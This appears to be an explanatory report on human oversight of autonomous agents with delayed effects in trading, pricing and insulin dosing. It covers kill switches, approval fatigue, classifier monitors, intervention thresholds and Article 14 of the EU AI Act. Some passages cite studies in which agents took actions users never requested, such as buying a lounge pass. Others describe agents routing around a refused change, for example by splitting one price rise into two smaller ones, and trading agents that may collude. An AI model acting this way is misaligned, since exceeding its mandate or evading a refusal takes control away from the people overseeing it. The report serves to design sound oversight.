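A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If software chooses the price, timing or quantity of an order, EU rules treat it as algorithmic trading even when a trader approves each order.

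The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran them at an internal gateway, so an order that failed the checks couldn't leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests.

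Market abuse, the slowest outcome to appear, received the least reliable attention. Some firms considered it mainly after trading, not during testing, and a few employees sometimes had to handle a large number of alerts. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to investigate and close alerts. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two of the ten firms to attest formally that they would make progress. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the one at Knight, where a limit existed but nobody had made it work.

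ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. But in its review, FMSB expects explanations to reach practical limits as models grow more complex, and would put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. FMSB's approach is more useful for stopping a fault in progress, because a price collar works whether or not anyone understands the model behind the order. An explanation matters more afterwards, when the firm has to decide whether it can safely restart the agent.

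### Approving every action or answering for the agent

At Knight's pace of about 1,500 trades a second, nobody could have approved each one. In her June 30 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called reliance on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants had told the Bank as much in February.

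Breeden's main concern about trading is that agents at different firms may respond to the same trigger in the same way and amplify a fall in the market. The risk grows if the agents' objectives drift. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also suggested researching, but did not yet propose, safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

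Others emphasize human accountability. FMSB wants coders, traders and managers to answer for what a machine does, just as they do for manual trading. *Mind the Bot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins of a Financial Markets Law Committee report, places liability for market abuse on whoever deploys the AI. The report also concludes that an AI can't be a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty to a client, so a firm with that duty probably can't hand over all its discretion to software.

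These views are compatible on the main point, because someone can be responsible for an agent without approving its orders. That person can set its limits, make sure they work, and decide when to stop it. Breeden takes this position too. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that Breeden also insisted that a human must be responsible for the model. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

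Accountability only helps if the responsible person has the means to act. Knight's senior staff were responsible for its trading, but they had a screen without limits and no rule for disconnecting the router. Punishing them afterwards might encourage other firms to prepare better, but it couldn't have stopped the orders.

FMSB and Breeden disagree mainly over whether existing rules are sufficient. FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules, since firms already have independent controls around their algorithms. Its members would bear much of the cost of new rules, but its description of current practice matches Breeden's. Breeden points out that the existing frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and may need to change.

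Breeden's case is strongest for harm that no single firm causes. Suppose 50 firms each allow an agent to sell up to 1,000 contracts a minute, and the same news prompts all the agents to sell at that limit. Together they sell 50,000 a minute, more than the market's average volume during the 2010 sell programme. Every agent has stayed within its limit and every manager has followed the rules. Only an exchange or a public authority can see the total and stop the selling.

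In September, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). A switch for AI alone could be hard to build, because AI in trading mostly feeds forecasts to ordinary software. Turning off only the AI might leave that software trading on old forecasts, while turning off the software would also withdraw its bids from a falling market.

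## When and how people should intervene

A stop switch for an agent is useful only if someone knows when to press it, which is hard to judge when each adjustment looks harmless and the results arrive late. An organisation could avoid this problem by having a person approve every adjustment in advance.

### Should a person approve every adjustment?

The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent does harm only through its adjustments.
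2. A person can examine every adjustment before it takes effect.
3. A person who examines an adjustment can tell whether it is harmful.
4. Therefore, a person who approves every adjustment can prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is false for some agents. For example, an agent can do harm by failing to adjust. If a pricing agent never lowers its prices when costs fall, it never makes a request that someone could refuse.

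Reviewing requests also takes time. Reviewing an insulin system's 288 requests a day would take 72 minutes at 15 seconds each, and some would arrive in the middle of the night. A manager who approves one round of prices a week has enough time, so this objection applies only to agents that make frequent requests.

Even people with enough time stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the commands of its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

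An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so people at work may be more careful, but probably not enough to match the classifier.

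Approval is most valuable when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, such as a patient's plan to go hiking. But the patient can tell the agent about the hike once instead of approving every dose that day. In many other cases, the reviewer sees only the agent's readings and explanation. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

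Ghanem proposes a way to measure this. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its adjustments, and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors that someone else plants as a test. If the agent and the reviewer fail independently, 2% of adjustments will contain an error that the reviewer misses. If the actual figure is 6%, the ratio of actual to expected is 3, which means that the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of errors that the agent makes.

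When feedback is delayed, even an attentive and independent reviewer often can't judge a single adjustment. A 1% price rise may be fine on its own but harmful as the 30th in a row. Its effect depends on adjustments the agent hasn't chosen yet and on customers who haven't yet responded to earlier ones. Requiring approval therefore works best for a few large or unusual changes.

### Where a person can step in

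An organisation can instead choose a few intervention points and make sure that the person at each one has the right information.

| Intervention point | What the person decides | What the person must see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and permitted range | What the agent should achieve, and how far it may go without asking | The longest outcome delay, and the result if the agent stays at the edge of the range |
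| Approving a move outside the range | Whether to allow an exception | Total change since the original baseline, and the expected result once effects in progress have appeared |
| Scheduled review | Whether the agent may continue | Slow outcomes, the dates of the adjustments behind them, and which recent adjustments have no results yet |
| Responding to an alarm | Whether to investigate, narrow the range or pause | The cause of the alarm, how often such alarms are false, an independent measurement, and effects in progress |
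| Takeover | What to set by hand, and when to hand back | The current setting, recent adjustments, and how much of their effect is still to come |
| Stopping | Whether stopping is safer than continuing | What will go on happening after the stop |
| Return to the fallback state | Which settings to restore | When someone last checked those settings, and effects in progress |

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over it and timely intervention. They note that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

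Effects still in progress are the easiest item to leave off a screen. Someone who sees only a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL may be tempted to give another dose of insulin, but they would have less reason to if the display read "180 now, 110 expected".

People seem to think harder about an agent's plans than its individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference supports having reviewers focus on the agent's goal and the range of adjustments it may make.

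People also have to make some decisions in advance when they set the range. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

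| How people controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Decided only the actions that a model referred to them | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set standing rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Some approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven actions was only a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But a range that refers most decisions back to a person gives little more protection than approving everything.

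Ghanem suggests five criteria for how much autonomy to allow an agent: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attackers. Most of these would support letting the agent make a single 1% price change alone. They are more useful when an organisation applies them to the largest total change that the range permits.

When an agent asks for approval, the request should describe the likely result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effects. A pricing agent that asks to "apply update 417" also leaves out the effects.

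When a person refuses a change, the system should also block other ways of reaching the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a manager refuses a 12% price rise, the software should also block two rises of 6%. The paper also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a long record of approvals is a poor reason to widen the agent's permitted range.

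### How likely a fault must be before someone acts

An alarm or an odd reading rarely proves that something is wrong, so a person has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability of a fault and C the cost of a needless intervention. Let L be the harm that acting now would avoid if the fault is real, after subtracting the cost of acting. Intervening gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

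p · L > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + L)

People need much less evidence to justify a mild intervention than a drastic one. Suppose a faulty pricing agent loses $1,000 a week and the next review is four weeks away, so acting today would avoid a $4,000 loss. If nothing is wrong, holding prices at the baseline until the review would cost $200. Holding prices is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 200 / 4,200, or about 5%. If withdrawing the agent altogether would cost $4,000 when nothing is wrong, the threshold for withdrawing it is 50%.

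Only the ratio of L to C matters, so a clinician can use the formula without putting a price on an episode of low glucose. L should include only the harm that acting now can still prevent, which excludes the loss of customers who have already left for good.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Waiting is often sensible when outcomes arrive quickly, but when they take eight weeks, waiting one more week provides very little new evidence and costs another $1,000 if the fault is real.

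The manager should decide whether to respond to an alarm based on the probability of a fault given the alarm. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of weeks, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. A real alarm then occurs in 0.8% of weeks and a false one in 4.95%, so the chance that an alarm is real is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.95), or about 14%. About six out of seven alarms are false, but the manager should still respond to every one because 14% is well above the 5% threshold for responding.

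A chain with 100 such agents would get about 300 alarms a year, of which about 42 would be real. Staff who have seen dozens of false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms, as Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 automatic emails about a real error. Raising the threshold would reduce alarms but let more faults continue. It is probably better to automate the mild response, such as holding the price, and have people investigate the cause.

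### How much harm builds up first

With delayed outcomes, the evidence for a decision also comes late. The total exposure is the harm that a fault does between the first bad adjustment and the end of its effects:

exposure = h × (D + T + R + P)

Here h is the harm per unit of time, D is the outcome delay, T is the detection time after the outcome becomes visible, and R is the response time. P is how long earlier actions keep having an effect after the response. The agent keeps making bad adjustments for D + T + R, and those adjustments keep doing harm for a further P.

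This is usually an upper estimate, because it counts harm at the full rate from start to finish, but it is too low when the damage accelerates. If a price drifts further from the right level every week and adds $100 to the weekly loss each time, the total loss after n weeks is about $50 × n². Doubling the time therefore quadruples the loss, from $5,000 after 10 weeks to $20,000 after 20.

For the faulty pricing agent that loses $1,000 a week, suppose outcomes take eight weeks to appear, a response takes one week, and customers take four more weeks to return to normal. A fault may become visible just after a review, so it could then go unnoticed for a full review interval.

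| Arrangement | Total time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Review every four weeks | 8 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 17 weeks | $17,000 |
| Review every week | 8 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 14 weeks | $14,000 |
| Review every four weeks, with a proxy that shows the fault after two weeks | 2 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 11 weeks | $11,000 |
| Review every four weeks, with a permitted range that halves the harm rate | 17 weeks | $8,500 |

Reviewing four times as often reduces the exposure by only 18%, because most of the time passes before there is anything to review. Narrowing the range reduces it much more, though it also limits the good the agent can do.

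An organisation can rearrange the formula to set a review interval. If H is the most harm it will accept from one fault, the interval can be at most H/h − D − R − P. With a limit of $20,000, the interval can be at most 20 − 13 = 7 weeks. With a limit of $12,000, the result is negative, so no review schedule is frequent enough and the firm would need a tighter range or an earlier signal.

This calculation assumes that a review catches every visible fault. If each review catches a given fault with probability q, the average detection time is the review interval multiplied by (1/q − ½). With four-weekly reviews, the average is two weeks for a perfect reviewer and eight weeks for one who catches 40% of faults at each review. Detection may take longer in practice, because someone who misses a fault once is likely to miss it again.

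Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a different interval by dividing the safety margin by the drift rate. In a reconstructed software workflow, the best achievable quality is 86% and the minimum acceptable is 75%, a gap of 11 percentage points. Azevedo subtracts 4.6 points for the complexity of the work, which leaves a safety margin of 6.4. If quality falls by 1.2 points per unit of time, the workflow can run for about 5.3 units before someone must intervene.

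Azevedo has tested the formula only in simulations based on the same theory, where it overestimates the safe time by about 20%. Correcting for that reduces the safe time from 5.3 to about 4.4. The formula also has no term for outcome delay. If quality takes three units of time to measure and a response takes one, a person has to start responding by time 3.4, using measurements from time 0.4, when quality had fallen by only half a point.

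Azevedo's formula estimates how long a slowly declining agent stays acceptable, while the exposure formula estimates the damage from a fault that has already begun. An agent could have either problem, so a cautious organisation would calculate both intervals, subtract the delays from Azevedo's, and use the shorter one.

### Complacency and lost skill

People can feel they have been thorough and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

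Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an overseer who becomes alert after an incident with a slow agent will have relaxed long before the next outcomes arrive.

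Learning the true results may help more. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement. But someone who oversees prices or long-term glucose control gets this kind of feedback months later, if at all.

Most of the evidence about people overseeing AI agents comes from software, which probably makes oversight look easier than it is elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls software an exception because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Dissanayake's participants could have found the defects by running a few more tests, but no same-day test can show how customers will respond to a price over the next eight weeks.

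The overseer's skill also matters. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests an overseer needs to know the work itself.

That knowledge fades without practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The evidence they cite for AI agents is still early and includes many self-reports. But the mechanism is easy to see in a shop where a manager sets prices by hand only when the agent breaks down, perhaps once in two years.

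### Taking over without overcorrecting

A person who takes over faces the same delay as the agent. In Sterman's Beer Game, players took into account, on average, only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received, so a person may well do worse than the software.

Injecting more insulin before the last dose has taken full effect can be dangerous. In the earlier example, the pump correctly gave 2.8 units to a person at 250 mg/dL, and an hour later the reading was still 215. If the worried user then injects another 2.1 units with a pen, the total is 4.9 units, which is 75% too much, and the person's calculated glucose level falls to 5 mg/dL unless they eat. The pump has no record of the injection, so it can't account for the extra insulin.

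Two controllers can destabilise a system that either could manage alone. In the simple model of delayed correction, a system with a delay of two decisions is stable only if the gain, the share of the visible error removed at each decision, is below 0.618. If the agent removes 40%, the system is stable. If a manager who doesn't trust the agent also removes 40%, the combined gain is 0.8 and the swings grow. Someone who takes over should therefore switch off the agent's adjustments first. Unless the danger is urgent, they should then leave the setting unchanged until the effects of earlier adjustments have appeared, or correct only the error that those effects won't remove.

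People also have to decide when to hand control back to the agent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats the human as reliable but expensive and the agent as cheap but prone to clusters of errors. Every switch between them carries a penalty, which discourages frequent handovers. The researchers found some evidence for the clusters in 950 benchmark runs, where an agent's earlier failures helped predict later ones. A recent error is therefore a reason for the human to take over and to wait before handing control back.

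In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch control between the human and the agent did better than leaving either in charge throughout. The researchers assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly, but detection is normally slow for a pricing agent. They acknowledge that slow detection would let incidents build up before a takeover and could make continuous supervision more valuable.

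Restarting the agent from an earlier point often isn't enough. Among the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. The person who intervenes should find and correct the cause before handing back control, and check that the agent's record includes what they did.

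### Remedies for human limits

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from research on automation. Several suit slow agents well:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A manager could write down a price after looking at costs, sales and pending effects.
- Reviewers examine related actions as a batch, so they can see the total change.
- The organisation plants known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.
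- Staff regularly do the task without the agent, to keep their skills.
- People who benefit from the agent's output don't oversee it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that make them think harder. Organisations should plant errors in copies of real records, never in live doses or orders. If a reviewer catches eight of 20 planted errors, the organisation can use 40% as the detection rate when it calculates detection time.

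Counting clicks would be a poor way to measure oversight. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The researchers think the people who fixed it may have been reading and reasoning during that time.

A reviewer's corrections can also hide an agent's decline. In Azevedo's software workflow, one stage's work was correct 62% of the time before review and 90% after. A manager who saw only the 90% might give that stage more freedom than its uncorrected work justified. Azevedo recommends recording quality both before and after correction. For an insulin-dosing agent, this would mean logging how often the user had to eat or take extra insulin to keep their glucose in range.

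Automatic checks can handle routine approvals. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and a pricing agent could use a similar rule. But a check on one action at a time would pass every 1% price rise, so there also needs to be a limit on the total increase. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

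### Three cases

The table applies the scheme to one fault in each domain. The times are illustrative. In the trading case, unwanted positions grow by about $2.5 million a second, which was Knight Capital's average rate.

| | Insulin | Pricing | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Correction doses are too large | Prices creep too high | Software repeats orders that are already filled |
| Outcome delay | 1 hour | 8 weeks | 1 second |
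| Detection time | 30 minutes | Up to 4 weeks | 1 second |
| Response time | 30 minutes | 1 week | 1 second |
| Earlier actions keep working | 4 hours | 4 weeks | Until someone closes the positions |
| Exposure | 6 hours of excess insulin | $17,000 | $7.5 million of positions when orders stop |
| First intervention | Pump suspends delivery, user eats carbohydrate | Software holds the baseline price, manager investigates | Position limit blocks orders |
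| What the person must see | Active insulin | Total change since the baseline, and sales still to respond | All positions and unfilled orders |
| Fallback state | Recently checked basal rates, once glucose has recovered | Baseline price, updated for costs | Trades that reduce risk only |

In the insulin case, two-thirds of the exposure comes after the response, so stopping the pump isn't enough and the person also has to eat. In the trading case, the limit must act automatically, because if a person took five minutes to notice the problem and five more to stop it, the unwanted positions would reach $1.5 billion. In the pricing case, people have plenty of time to think, but reacting faster would achieve little while the outcomes are eight weeks away.

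### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
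- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but it normally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that both dates cover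 the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them.

An insulin controller is part of a medical device, so the 2028 date would probably apply to it if it meets the Act's definition of AI. Annex III covers pricing for life and health insurance but not retail pricing or securities trading, so most of the pricing and trading agents described here would fall outside Article 14.

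For an agent with delayed effects, the hardest requirement to meet is halting in a safe state. If an insulin pump stops while four units of insulin are still active, its user isn't yet safe. To meet the purpose of the rule, a manufacturer would have to show the user how much insulin is still active and what to do until it wears off.
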